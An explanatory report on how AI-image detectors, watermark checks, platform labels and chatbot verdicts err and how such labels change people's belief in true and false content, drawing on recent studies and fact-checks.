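# How automated authenticity verdicts shape what ordinary people believe

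## What automated authenticity verdicts are and how their effect on belief is measured

An automated authenticity verdict is a machine-generated statement telling a reader that a photograph, video, voice recording or written claim is real, fake, AI-made or undecided. These judgements used to come mainly from specialists such as picture editors and fact-checkers. Software now gives them to anyone with a phone, through detection websites, watermark checks in search engines, labels on social media posts and chatbot answers. Psychologists and communication researchers have begun to test how these verdicts affect people's beliefs. Most of their experiments use labels written by the researchers, and few give participants a working detector. Researchers who write the labels decide in advance which ones will be wrong, so their experiments don't reproduce the unplanned errors of a working detector.

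### Four answers about one picture

Suppose a picture of a flooded airport terminal arrives in a family group chat during a week of heavy storms. The light looks slightly off, and nobody knows who took it. A cautious family member could check it in four ways.

A statistical detector is a program trained on many images known to come from either cameras or AI generators. It examines the pixels for patterns that separate the two groups. *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) describes the traces that generation leaves in videos of faces, such as inconsistent shading, badly aligned edges around the face, and mouth movements that don't match the speech. Viewers can see some of these traces, but only an algorithm can detect others. The detector typically outputs a score, such as "87% likely AI-generated". This score reflects how closely the file resembles the AI-generated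 examples in the training data, not the probability that this particular picture is fake. The program has no outside information about the scene in the picture.

A watermark reader has the much narrower task of looking for a watermark, a hidden signal that a generator puts in its output so that software can recognise it later. Finding one is good evidence that a particular company's generator made or altered the file. If the reader finds nothing, the picture may have come from a camera or a generator without a watermark, or somebody may have removed the signal. Provenance data, an attached record of how a file was made and edited, can be interpreted in much the same way. Content Credentials, the best-known format, can also document that a picture came from a camera, if the record survives copying and reposting.

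A platform label is a short notice beside a post, such as "made with AI". The platform may have added it because the uploader ticked a box, the file carried a mark, or the platform's own detector flagged it. People often cannot tell which. If a post has no label, the platform has made no statement about its authenticity, though people may assume it has been checked and cleared.

The chatbot is the hardest of the four to characterize because the evidence behind its answer changes from one question to the next. It may run a watermark check, search the web for earlier copies of the picture, or just comment on how the water looks, and its answer is equally fluent in every case.

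Suppose the detector returns its 87%, the watermark reader finds no watermark, the platform shows no label, and the chatbot says that the airport did flood on Tuesday. All four results can be correct if someone illustrated a real flood with an image from a generator that doesn't add watermarks.

### Authenticity and veracity

The apparent conflict comes from confusing authenticity with veracity. Authenticity is whether an item is what it appears to be, such as an unaltered recording of a real event, while veracity is whether the claim it conveys is true, whatever tool was used to make it. The European Commission (2026) makes the same distinction in its guidelines on AI labelling, where authenticity concerns an item's source or creation process and truthfulness concerns the factual correctness of what it represents.

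A correct verdict about an image can still lead someone to a false belief. For example, an unaltered photograph of a flood at another airport ten years ago might be captioned as showing the local airport this week. A detector that finds no trace of AI in it is right, and so is a watermark reader that finds no mark, but a person who concludes from either result that the local airport is under water is mistaken.

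The opposite case is an AI illustration of a true story. In one of the European Commission's examples, a science presenter walks through mountains while an AI-altered background shows how far the glaciers have retreated. The Commission does not count this as a deepfake, because it does not mislead the audience. A detector might still flag the footage as AI-made, and a viewer who reads "AI-made" as "untrue" would then doubt something accurate.

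Many machine verdicts report whether AI generated an item. They don't directly address whether the item is what it appears to be or whether the event it shows happened. A person can fake a photograph with ordinary editing software and no AI, and an AI drawing openly presented as one deceives nobody. If readers conclude from a verdict of AI origin that an image is not what it appears to be, and then that the event it shows did not happen, they are making those inferences themselves.

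### Why verdicts have spread

Part of the growth is due to law. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the page introducing the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. It requires companies that provide generators to put machine-readable marks in the output, and organisations that use generators to tell people when they are looking at a deepfake. A 2026 amendment gave generators already on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking duty, a grace period that is now over, as the AI-law commentator Luiza Jarovsky noted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). A large company that fails to mark its output risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

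A provider must make a detection tool available to anyone exposed to its output, with results a human can read. The law refers to informing people at first exposure, which the European Commission interprets as the moment when someone opens the tool to verify an item. This verdict therefore reaches only people who already have doubts. Deepfake labels, by contrast, must be visible or audible without any tool, so a hidden mark is not enough. The labelling duty covers only professional use, which excludes private pranks, and is lighter for evident satire and art. For a ready-made design, organisations can use the optional EU icon in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary document published on 10 June 2026.

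China's measures took effect earlier, on 1 September 2025, and require more of platforms. Generators must add both visible labels and hidden metadata. Platforms must check uploads for the metadata and tell users whether a post is AI-made, possibly AI-made or suspected of being AI-made, in effect a graded verdict on each item. The EU guidelines only encourage platforms to preserve the marks they receive.

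Companies have added checking tools to products people already use. Indicator, a publication on digital deception, reported in May 2026 that Google had extended checks for SynthID, its watermark, from the Gemini app to Chrome and several search products. A user uploads a file and asks whether AI created it. In the same week, OpenAI adopted SynthID for its own generators, improved how it embeds Content Credentials, and opened a web page that checks whether an image came from its products. These tools cover only the generators that take part in the scheme. Websites that claim to remove SynthID already exist, and OpenAI cautioned in its announcement that no single provenance technique is enough.

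### Measuring the effect on belief

A verdict that makes people doubt false items may also make them doubt true ones, so researchers measure discernment, which is belief in true items minus belief in false items. Higher discernment is better. Suppose that before a labelling scheme starts, 70% of people believe the average true item and 40% believe the average false one, so discernment is 30 percentage points. After it starts, belief in true items falls to 60% and belief in false items falls to 35%. Discernment has dropped to 25 points, which means people have become more sceptical but worse at telling true items from false ones. Measuring only belief in false items would make the scheme look successful.

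The loss is even bigger if most of what people see is true. Discernment gives true and false items equal weight, whatever their shares in a real feed. If one item in ten is false, the people in this example would judge 69% of items correctly before the scheme and 60.5% after it.

A companion measure shows which way people err. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, take the distance between people's ratings of true items and full belief, and subtract the distance between their ratings of false items and full disbelief. A positive result means that people err towards doubt. In the worked example, the first distance grows from 30 points to 40 and the second shrinks from 40 to 35, so the measure rises from −10 to +5, meaning that people have gone from slightly too credulous to slightly too suspicious.

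Both measures depend on which belief the researcher asked about. "Is this a real recording?" and "Did this happen?" can have different right answers for the same clip, yet some studies average the two kinds of judgement. Wegmann and colleagues measured credibility as the mean of ratings for how accurate, authentic and believable a video seemed. In one of their experiments, 365 US adults watched a lesson on viruses, and some saw a version in which the presenter's face, voice or both were deepfaked. The deepfake artefacts lowered credibility, although the script was the same in every version. The combined score cannot separate viewers who rightly doubted the recording from viewers who wrongly doubted the virology.

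Other terms describe how a person responds to the machine's verdict. Overreliance is following a wrong verdict, and underreliance is rejecting a correct one. An experimenter who knows whether each item is authentic can count both. For a person who doesn't know, the best policy available is calibrated trust, which means relying on the machine as much as its accuracy on the case at hand warrants.

Suppose a detector correctly classifies 90% of original files and 60% of blurry screenshots, while a person working unaided is right 65% of the time on either. Following the tool on originals is sensible, even though the person will accept a wrong verdict on one file in ten, which counts as overreliance. Following it on screenshots lowers the person's accuracy from 65% to 60%. A count of overreliance alone therefore doesn't show that anyone trusted the tool too much. The European Commission lists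 helping people "calibrate their trust" among the purposes of the EU rules. That is hard to achieve with a bare "AI-generated" notice, because people also need some idea of how often the tool errs on items of that kind.

### What people manage without a verdict

How much a verdict could help depends on how well people judge without one. For *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) recruited 973 US adults in November 2025 and showed each of them 18 silent clips of everyday scenes. Half were recordings, and half came from the generators Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants classified 62.5% of the clips correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They did about as well on recordings (63.5%) as on generated clips (61.5%) and showed no significant bias towards either answer.

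Chen and Goh (2026), in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, found a higher accuracy of 76% among 195 adults aged 21 to 40. Each participant judged two real clips and two deepfakes of public figures, and accuracy was 79% for the real clips and 72% for the fakes. The clips had sound, and participants could consider whether the politician would really say those things. The fakes used techniques such as face swapping and lip-syncing. None of this helps someone judge a stranger's footage of a flood, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to ordinary scenes from unknown sources. Even that figure may now be too high, since the clips behind it were made with generators from late 2025.

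Whether people appear overconfident depends on how researchers measure it. Before starting, participants in the study by Xue and colleagues expected to get 61.9% right, almost exactly what they achieved. Their average certainty about individual clips, 63.7%, was also close to their accuracy. But they ranked themselves 12.8 percentile points too high on average. Part of that gap may reflect real ability rather than overconfidence, because participants compared themselves with American adults in general, while the researchers computed actual ranks within the online sample, which may be better at this task than the public.

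Individual scores also varied widely around the averages. The lowest-scoring quarter got 45% right after expecting 59%, and the top quarter got 82% after expecting 64%. Much of this variation could be luck, because the test had only 18 clips. If everyone had the same ability, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, and the observed figure was 14. Many people in the bottom quarter were therefore unlucky as well as unskilled, and the true gap between their ability and their expectations is smaller than the measured 14-point gap.

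Chen and Goh measured calibration differently, using expected calibration error. This sorts judgements into groups by stated confidence, then averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. Someone who is 80% confident about ten videos and right about six has a gap of 20 points. The error was 0.24 for real videos and 0.32 for deepfakes. The absolute values are not very informative because each person judged only two videos of each kind. With so few, even a perfectly calibrated person who is right 75% of the time would show an error of about 0.28 by chance. The average confidence ratings are more useful. They were almost the same for both kinds, 3.57 and 3.56 on a five-point scale, so people felt no less sure about the kind they got wrong more often.

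Misplaced certainty matters most for tools that check a clip only when someone asks, because a person who feels sure that a clip is real has little reason to check before sharing. In the study by Xue and colleagues, overconfidence was correlated with greater willingness to share clips that participants believed were real recordings, but this does not show that overconfidence caused the willingness to share.

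Far more research has examined how people judge whether news is true. Pfänder and Altay pooled 303 effect sizes from 67 articles, covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries who rated true headlines and headlines that fact-checkers had found false. People rated the true ones as more accurate by 1.12 standard deviations, a large effect, and 298 of the 303 estimates were in the same direction. They were also somewhat better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news, by 0.32 standard deviations. Participants told true news from false about equally well whether or not it suited their political side, but they were far more sceptical of news that did not.

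Asking people to rate accuracy may put them on their guard, so their excess doubt could be smaller in everyday life than in surveys. If the measurements are right, though, there is more to gain from helping people accept true news than from making them warier of false news, and a "fake" warning can do only the latter. The excess doubt was larger in studies that showed headlines with pictures than in studies that showed headlines alone, but the studies also differed in other ways.

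## How often verdicts are wrong and what a "fake" verdict proves

An automated tool can make two kinds of mistake: a false positive, where it calls a real item fake, and a false negative, where it calls a fake real or leaves it unmarked. Someone who sees only one verdict can't tell how often the tool makes either mistake, but the verdict's value depends on both error rates and on how common fakes are among the items people check.

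### From a score to a verdict

A statistical detector gives each picture a score, and its operator chooses the threshold above which a picture is labeled "fake". No threshold separates real pictures from fakes perfectly, because their scores overlap. A blurry, heavily compressed real photograph can score higher than a well-made fake.

Suppose a detector with a threshold of 50 out of 100 catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real pictures. If the operator raises the threshold to 80, the detector might wrongly flag only 1% of real pictures, but it might also catch only 70% of fakes. At a threshold of 20, it might catch 97% of fakes and wrongly flag 20% of real pictures. Each picture's score is the same in all three cases, and the operator is only choosing which mistake the detector makes more often. Some operators set two thresholds and return "undecided" for scores in between, which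 avoids some errors but leaves some pictures without an answer.

The best threshold depends on what happens after a flag. A newsroom where an editor rechecks every flagged picture can use a low one, but a platform that labels posts publicly without human review has reason to set it high.

### From a verdict to a probability

Since this detector catches 90% of fakes, it is tempting to think that a picture it flags has a 90% chance of being fake. But 90% is the chance of a "fake" verdict when the picture is fake. The reader needs the reverse, the chance that the picture is fake given the verdict, and Bayes' formula supplies it:

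P(fake | "fake" verdict) = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Here s is the share of fakes the detector catches, f is the share of real items it wrongly flags, and b is the base rate, the share of fakes among the items people check.

If 2% of pictures are fake, a set of 1,000 contains 20 fakes and 980 real pictures. The detector catches 18 of the fakes and wrongly flags 49 real pictures, so only 18 of its 67 "fake" verdicts, or about 27%, are right. If 50% of the pictures are fake, the same detector catches 450 fakes and wrongly flags 25 real pictures, so about 95% of its "fake" verdicts are right.

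At the low base rate, a "fake" verdict is still informative because it raises the probability of a fake from 2% to 27%, but that isn't enough to conclude that the picture is fake. Raising the threshold to 80 would increase the probability to 59%, but the detector would then miss 30% of fakes instead of 10%.

Dividing s by f gives the factor by which a "fake" verdict multiplies the odds that an item is fake, which makes detectors easier to compare. For this detector the factor is 90/5, or 18. A tool that catches far fewer fakes can give equally strong "fake" verdicts if it also raises proportionally fewer false alarms.

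The base rate of AI-generated content depends on who is checking and why. According to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of what the British fact-checking charity checks. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) examines about 66,000 pairs of image posts and critical notes from Community Notes, the system through which users of X attach corrections to misleading posts. It classifies 16.3% of the images as AI-generated. Both figures describe material that had already aroused suspicion, so the share in an ordinary feed is presumably much lower. A platform that scans every upload therefore needs a far lower false-positive rate than a person who checks only pictures that look odd.

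In the same collection, 60.2% of the images and 75.6% of the videos were authentic but presented in a misleading context, so a detector would be correct to call them real.

The formula also needs error rates for the kind of item being checked, which may differ from the tool's average. The chief executive of ZeroGPT, a detection company, told the news-rating firm NewsGuard that resizing, compression, unusual lighting, high contrast and blur can all cause false positives, and that news images from conflict zones often have several of these qualities. The same qualities may also make people suspicious enough to check an image. If so, the false-positive rate is higher for the pictures people upload than for photographs in general.

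### Detectors on images that circulate online

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the most current figures in *WildAIGC-Bench*. In October, they tested 24 systems on 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. They found the fakes by following news events and fact-checks, and human reviewers included an image only if there was specific evidence that AI was involved, such as the creator's admission or the original photograph. Ten of the systems were conventional detectors that examine visual patterns, six were language models specialised in image forensics, and eight were general-purpose models of the kind behind chatbots. The general-purpose models received only the image and a request for a verdict with a short reason.

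The researchers scored each system by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of fakes it catches and the share of real photographs it accepts. Guessing gives 50%. The conventional detectors averaged 58%, the forensic models 60% and the general-purpose models 73%. The best single system, Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash, reached 79%. The table applies Bayes' formula to the error rates of five of the systems, taking 16% as the share of AI images among those that drew notes on X.

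| System | Fakes caught | Real photographs wrongly flagged | "Fake" verdict right at 2% base rate | At 16% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example above | 90% | 5% | 27% | 77% | 95% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash (general) | 60% | 1.6% | 44% | 88% | 97% |
| Kimi-K3 (general) | 57% | 3.1% | 27% | 78% | 95% |
| B-Free (conventional) | 36% | 3.1% | 19% | 69% | 92% |
| FakeVLM (forensic) | 66.5% | 49.5% | 3% | 20% | 57% |
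| PGC (conventional) | 15.5% | 14.6% | 2% | 17% | 52% |

Kimi-K3 misses 43% of the fakes, but its "fake" verdicts are as trustworthy as those of the worked example because it also wrongly flags fewer real photographs. PGC flags fakes and real photographs at almost the same rate, so its verdict gives the reader almost no evidence about whether a photograph is fake.

The figures for the 2% base rate are uncertain. Gemini-3.8-Flash wrongly flagged ten of the 638 photographs, so its true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.8% to 2.9%, and its 44% figure could be anywhere from 30% to 60%. The photographs are also a favourable sample, since they came from sources with credits and editorial records. Pictures that have passed through several phones and been screenshotted would probably produce more false positives.

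These systems do much better on older test collections. PE-518, a detector that Yu and colleagues trained as a baseline, averaged 95% balanced accuracy across eight other benchmarks and 61% on this one. A different threshold would not restore the loss, because the scores themselves had become less informative. The researchers calculated how often each conventional detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random real photograph, which doesn't depend on any threshold, and that rate fell by 7 to 45 percentage points. Accuracy claims in advertising therefore deserve caution, since they can rest on the easier collections.

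Small edits account for some of the difficulty. The researchers had the original photographs for 20 edited images, and for 17 of these pairs, most systems accepted both versions as real. In one case, somebody had used AI to remove two parked vehicles from a photograph, then submitted it as evidence of having cleared a fire hazard. None of the 24 systems told the two versions apart.

The general-purpose models lead partly because of their knowledge of the world. Shown a picture of the Hollywood sign in flames, Kimi-K3 flagged it partly because the real sign had survived the wildfire. This knowledge doesn't help with an event that happened an hour ago. Some of these well-known fakes may also have been in the models' training data, which would inflate their scores. The models also rely on surrounding text and visible marks. In a comparison of the original and cropped versions of 126 images,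 cropping lowered the share of fakes that the general-purpose models caught by an average of 13 percentage points. On 12 posts where the crop removed both a sign of AI generation and the text of the claim, the share fell by 45 points.

Checking a picture with a second tool often adds little. At least three quarters of the 24 systems accepted the same 222 fakes as real, 37% of the total, so agreement between tools that a picture is real is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers also paired conventional detectors with general-purpose models and flagged an image if either tool did. Only 35 of the 80 pairs had higher balanced accuracy than the general-purpose model alone. In the rest, extra false alarms cancelled the gain from catching more fakes.

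Chrysidis and colleagues found lower accuracy when they tested six somewhat older systems on 10,866 AI-generated images from X and an equal number of authentic but miscaptioned ones. Accuracy ranged from 58% to 70%, and the systems wrongly flagged between 15% and 31% of the authentic images. The researchers used the images as X users had shared them, which may be one reason the false-positive rates are so much higher than most of those in the October test. Some of the apparent errors are probably labeling mistakes. The researchers assigned labels with keywords and a language model, and a manual check agreed with 91% of the labels for AI-generated images.

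GPT-5-mini had the best precision in that test, with 79% of its "fake" verdicts correct. But half of the test images were AI-made, while the researchers found that only 16.3% of X images with notes were. At that share and with the same error rates, only about 42% of its "fake" verdicts would be correct, if the tool treated all the other images like the real ones in the test.

The systems also caught fewer of the newer fakes. RINE, a conventional detector, caught 75% of AI-generated images from early 2023 but 39% of those from late 2025, while the rate for Gemma 3, a general-purpose model, fell from 82% to 62%. False-positive rates stayed roughly level. A detector that nobody updates therefore catches fewer fakes over time while raising about as many false alarms, so its "fake" verdicts become weaker evidence that an image is fake.

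In *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users, Often Declaring Authentic Content Fake*, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) tested five commercial detection websites for NewsGuard. Many people would go to such sites first, but neither of the other two studies covered them. They took 15 authentic photographs related to the war between the United States and Iran and made a lightly retouched and a heavily altered AI version of each. They ran all 45 images through every tool and counted a score of 50% or more as "AI-generated". The tools wrongly called authentic photographs AI-generated in 10 of 75 verdicts (13%). ScamAI made six of the mistakes, ZeroGPT three and AI or Not one, while Hive and Sightengine made none.

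Fifteen photographs are too few to show that a tool is reliable, because one that wrongly flags 18% of authentic photographs would still have a one in 20 chance of clearing all 15. Hive and Sightengine were also the weakest on the heavily altered images. Sightengine caught five of 15. NewsGuard counts nine for Hive but also gives it a 73% detection rate, which would mean 11. One would expect this pattern from tools with high thresholds for flagging an image. But AI or Not caught all 15 altered images with only one false positive, so the tools may differ in quality as well as in threshold.

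The retouched photographs show a disagreement about what counts as manipulation. NewsGuard had asked AI tools only to improve the lighting and blur unnecessary elements in the background. ScamAI flagged 93% of the results, and Hive and Sightengine each flagged 27%. ScamAI's co-founder defended such flags by saying that the company counts any AI filter as manipulation. Viewers may not realise that a flag can refer to such a minor edit. In a case NewsGuard described, Hive gave a video of the Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu in a café a 96.9% probability of being AI-generated, and X users cited the result as proof that he was dead. Comparison with other images of the café confirmed that the video was authentic. A filter or light edit that blurred the background had apparently raised the score.

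### Watermark readers and platform labels

A watermark reader doesn't rely on how a picture looks, but it can detect only content from generators that take part in its scheme. Anthropic does not participate in SynthID, and images from open-source models outside the programme carry no mark, according to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. A reader may also miss some content from generators within the scheme. In July the Gemini chatbot could detect only content from Google's own tools, so people had to use OpenAI's separate website to check a ChatGPT image. "No watermark found" therefore doesn't mean "real", and how much it should reassure anyone depends on the share of fakes that carry a mark the reader can detect.

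Watermark detection can work very well when a watermark is present. In July 2026 a picture that appeared to show the US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed spread on Reddit and X while he was largely absent from public life. The fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID watermark in it, which had survived screenshots and reposting. In September a picture showed the British home secretary wearing a keffiyeh as a headscarf. Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) traced it to OpenAI's tools through the same kind of watermark.

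Heavy cropping can stop a detection tool from recognising images made by its own company's generator. Vyas and Davis (2026), in *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped AI images*, tested a preview tool that Meta released with its image generator, Muse Image. The tool recognised all 40 original images that Reuters made with the generator, but failed to verify 55% of them after the journalists cropped them to between a third and a half of their original size. Meta's website had said that the tool could identify its images even after cropping. The company replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may destroy the signal. Sarah Barrington, who researches AI at the University of California, Berkeley, told Reuters that catching even 90% of cases would be a great leap from catching none. That is a fair defence of marking AI images as a policy, but it doesn't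 help a person whose cropped picture returns no match.

False positives are a more serious problem for this kind of tool, because people treat a detected watermark as close to proof. Google opened its standalone SynthID Detector to everyone on 7 October 2026 (Constantin, 2026). Two weeks later, Full Fact (2026) reported that the tool had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. The evidence that the images are real is mainly the posters' word, and they could have used an AI-assisted editing function without realising it. But Google updated the detector after the investigation, which suggests that at least some of the results needed correcting. These five cases don't establish an error rate, but even a rate of one in 1,000 would produce 1,000 wrong accusations for every million real images that people check.

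Platform labels depend on more steps: the generator has to add a mark, the mark has to survive the upload, and the platform has to read it and display a label. Indicator tested the whole process in 2026 by posting more than 200 AI-generated images and videos, made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, on five platforms that had promised to label such content. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of the items, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Results also varied with the generator and the device used for the upload. One cause was that Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to images from its own meta.ai generator, even though it sits on the steering committee of the group behind that standard. Because every item was AI-made, the test could measure missed fakes but not false positives.

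Users have since complained about Instagram's false positives too. In September 2026 The Verge reported that Instagram was putting an "AI Content" label on photographs made without generative AI, according to the people who posted them, while leaving real AI imagery unlabelled. A summary of the report, gen-ai.news' *Instagram's AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026), gives the example of pictures edited with the background remover in Canva, a design program. The complaints have not been counted, so they show that errors occur but not how often. The cause is unclear, but Meta's *Labeling AI Content* explains that its labels have relied on industry-standard signals in the file and on users' own disclosures. A signal left by an editing program could therefore trigger a label on an ordinary photograph. On 2 December Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*,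 reported that Instagram was making creators more responsible for labelling. Honest creators can label AI content that the software misses, but people who want to deceive have no reason to do so.

### When a chatbot delivers the verdict

Chatbots can also introduce errors, either by misjudging a picture without using a detector or by misreporting a detector's correct result.

*AI's blind spot* (Eugenio, Romero and Chopra, 2025), an article by the news agency AFP, describes early examples of the first problem. A viral picture appeared to show a former Philippine lawmaker, wanted in a corruption case, in Portugal. Google's AI Mode told users that it was authentic, but AFP's fact-checkers traced it to a web developer who had made it with Google's own image generator. Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot likewise accepted as real a picture of a protest in Pakistan-administered Kashmir that Gemini had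 generated. Having produced an image doesn't help a model recognise it later unless the system checks for a watermark or keeps a record. The article also mentions a test by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, in which seven chatbots failed to identify correctly where ten photojournalists' pictures came from. That is a harder task than judging whether a picture is real.

In a longer trial that began in February 2026, Full Fact's reporters asked several models a neutrally phrased question about each claim just before publishing their own article on it, and asked again afterwards. In the first five months, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors by three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT, 33 before publication and six after. In 14 of the 33, at least one model accepted an AI-made or edited picture or video as real, such as a fake image of a Ryanair cabin window. In ten more, models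 gave the wrong place, date or event for real footage. Only one error involved calling real footage fake. Gemini 3.1 Pro described footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, and repeated this answer after Full Fact had published its article.

This imbalance doesn't show that chatbots are generally too trusting, because fact-checkers mostly investigate false claims, so the trial gave the models many chances to accept a fake and few to reject something real. It is also impossible to calculate an error rate from the 39 errors without the number of questions. Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and said that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them. But by then chatbots could find Full Fact's articles online, and several models in the trial had corrected their answers by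 citing those articles. OpenAI pointed out that the questions linked to social media posts instead of including the image files, which matters if a model cannot open the link. The trial is therefore better evidence about breaking news, when no fact-check exists yet, than about how a current app handles an uploaded picture.

The second problem became public on 22 January 2026. The homeland security secretary had posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong looking composed during her arrest, and less than an hour later the White House had posted the same scene with her in tears. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide if Its Own AI Made Doctored* describes how journalists followed Google's instructions and asked Gemini to check three files for SynthID: the White House picture, a cropped and re-encoded copy of it, and the earlier photograph. Gemini answered that Google's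 AI had probably generated or modified the first two, and that the third appeared to be the original. The Intercept published that finding. When Google could not reproduce it, the journalists tried again, and Gemini answered that the White House picture was authentic, without mentioning SynthID. On a third attempt, less than an hour later, it answered that, according to SynthID, Google's AI had not made the image.

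The second answer looks like a chatbot error. Gemini gave no sign of having consulted the detector, and it described the woman as stoic when asked about the picture of her crying. The first and third answers are harder to interpret. The detector may have found a watermark that wasn't there or missed one that was, or Gemini may have misreported a correct result. Outsiders had no other way to run the check at the time, and Google never explained the discrepancy. Nobody seriously disputed that the picture was doctored. Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who was present, said she had not cried, and the White House called the post a meme. But someone could have doctored the picture with another company's software, so "not made with Google AI" could be true of a manipulated image.

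In July the fact-checking site Lead Stories isolated such a fault by testing files whose origin it knew. *Warning* describes how Schenk generated an image and a video with Gemini and recorded a real photograph and a real video with a phone. He opened four chats, uploaded one file in each and asked whether it had a SynthID watermark, then repeated the question with a second file of the opposite kind. In all four chats, Gemini gave the second file the first file's result, so that it found no watermark in an AI video uploaded after a real one and called a real video AI-made when it followed an AI one. Because the answer depended on the order of the uploads, the fault most likely lay in how the chatbot handled the results, not in the detector. Google told Lead Stories on 16 July that it had fixed the fault worldwide, and the site's own tests appeared to confirm this. The fault does not obviously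 explain the January case, where Gemini's first answer had distinguished between files in the same chat.

Errors of this kind can make even an excellent detector's verdicts unreliable by the time they reach the user. Suppose a watermark reader finds a mark in 90% of fakes and wrongly finds one in only 0.1% of real pictures. If 2% of the pictures checked are fake, its positive results are right about 95% of the time. If a chatbot then reports the opposite result one time in 20, the user's false-positive rate rises from 0.1% to about 5%, and a "fake" verdict is right only about 26% of the time. Google's standalone detector, open to the public since October, lets people get the result without going through a chatbot.

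## How an AI label changes belief in the item that carries it

Even when a machine's verdict is correct and reaches the reader unchanged, the reader still has to decide what it implies. Most AI labels describe an item's origin, but readers usually want to know whether its claim is true. Researchers have studied how readers interpret labels by attaching their own to items, all accurate except for some deliberate errors.

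### From "AI-made" to "untrue"

Suppose the picture of the flooded airport now carries an "AI-generated" label. The label changes a reader's belief about the flood only if the reader notices it, concludes that a generator produced the picture, and then decides what that implies about the flood.

Readers may not notice an AI label. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that some respondents did not at first see the small banner under the image, although each of them saw only one post. Readers who do notice a label may misjudge how much AI contributed.

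An AI label on a picture is often not a good reason to conclude that the event it shows didn't happen. Suppose that after a week of storms, a reader thought there was a 30% chance that the airport had flooded, and what looked like a photograph of the flood raised that to 80%. Learning that the picture was AI-generated removes that evidence, so the reader's estimate should return to about 30%. It might fall somewhat lower if the reader thinks people mostly fabricate pictures of things that didn't happen. But a reader who drops to 5% because of the label alone is treating it as strong evidence that the airport didn't flood.

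A written post has no photographic evidence for an AI label to discredit, so the label should make people doubt the post only if AI-written posts are false more often than others. Suppose 20% of posts are false, and AI wrote 30% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones. An AI label then raises the probability that a post is false from 20% to 43%. If AI wrote the same share of both, the label carries no information about truth and shouldn't change belief, but someone scrolling through a feed doesn't know either share.

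### Labels on misleading images

In two experiments with a total of 7,579 Americans, Wittenberg and colleagues compared labels about how an image was made with labels about its potential to mislead. Each person saw one social media post containing an image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as both AI-generated and misleading. Participants first said how likely they were to share or otherwise engage with the post, then did an unrelated task, and then rated their belief in the post's main claim.

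In an October 2023 study, 3,223 people saw either an unlabelled post or one labelled "AI-Generated", "Artificial", "Manipulated" or "False". The "AI-Generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. These effects are small, since a fall of 0.2 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The difference between "AI-Generated" and "Manipulated" was statistically significant, but the difference between "AI-Generated" and "False" was not.

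The December experiment, with 4,356 people, tested statements about how an image was made and warnings about harm, both separately and together. Labels said that the image was "generated using artificial intelligence" or "edited or digitally altered", that it "could mislead people", or both. The label combining AI origin with the warning lowered belief most, by 0.34 standard deviations. The published averages imply that the two had similar effects alone, with the AI wording lowering belief by about 0.23 standard deviations and the warning by about 0.21.

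Participants seem to have read the AI wording as information about truth. They rated "AI-generated" 0.21 standard deviations higher than "could mislead people" for helping them understand whether the content was true or false, although only the second label bears directly on that question. The October participants, by contrast, rated "AI-Generated" as the least helpful of their four labels for this purpose. People did distinguish the image from the claim to some extent. Across all the December labels, the credibility of the image fell by 0.34 standard deviations and belief in the claim by 0.25.

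Sharing intentions changed less than belief. Labels of all kinds together lowered them by 0.15 standard deviations in October and 0.11 in December. The plain AI label lowered them by 0.04 and 0.07, and neither change was statistically significant. The plain label may still reduce sharing, since the margin of error in October allows a fall of up to 0.15, about the size of the measured fall in belief. But there is reason to expect a smaller effect on sharing, because people share things that are funny or striking, and an AI label need not make a picture less so.

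In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed 105 students AI-generated images with three levels of labelling. The fullest label named the model and warned that the image might not represent real events accurately. Students found it clearer and more informative than a bare "AI-generated" label, but found the images about equally believable. The study was small, and because all the AI images had labels, it can't show whether labelling itself affected belief.

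Because every image in the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues was misleading, any loss of belief counted as an improvement.

### The same label on true and false headlines

Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested AI labels on both true and false items in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*. Their two experiments had 4,976 participants. In the first, in late summer 2023, Americans saw 16 news headlines, half of them true, each with an image. ChatGPT had written half of the true headlines and half of the false ones. Some participants saw no labels, and others saw AI labels on all or some of the AI-written headlines. One group also saw AI labels on half of the human-written headlines. Another group saw a "False" label on every false headline and no AI labels.

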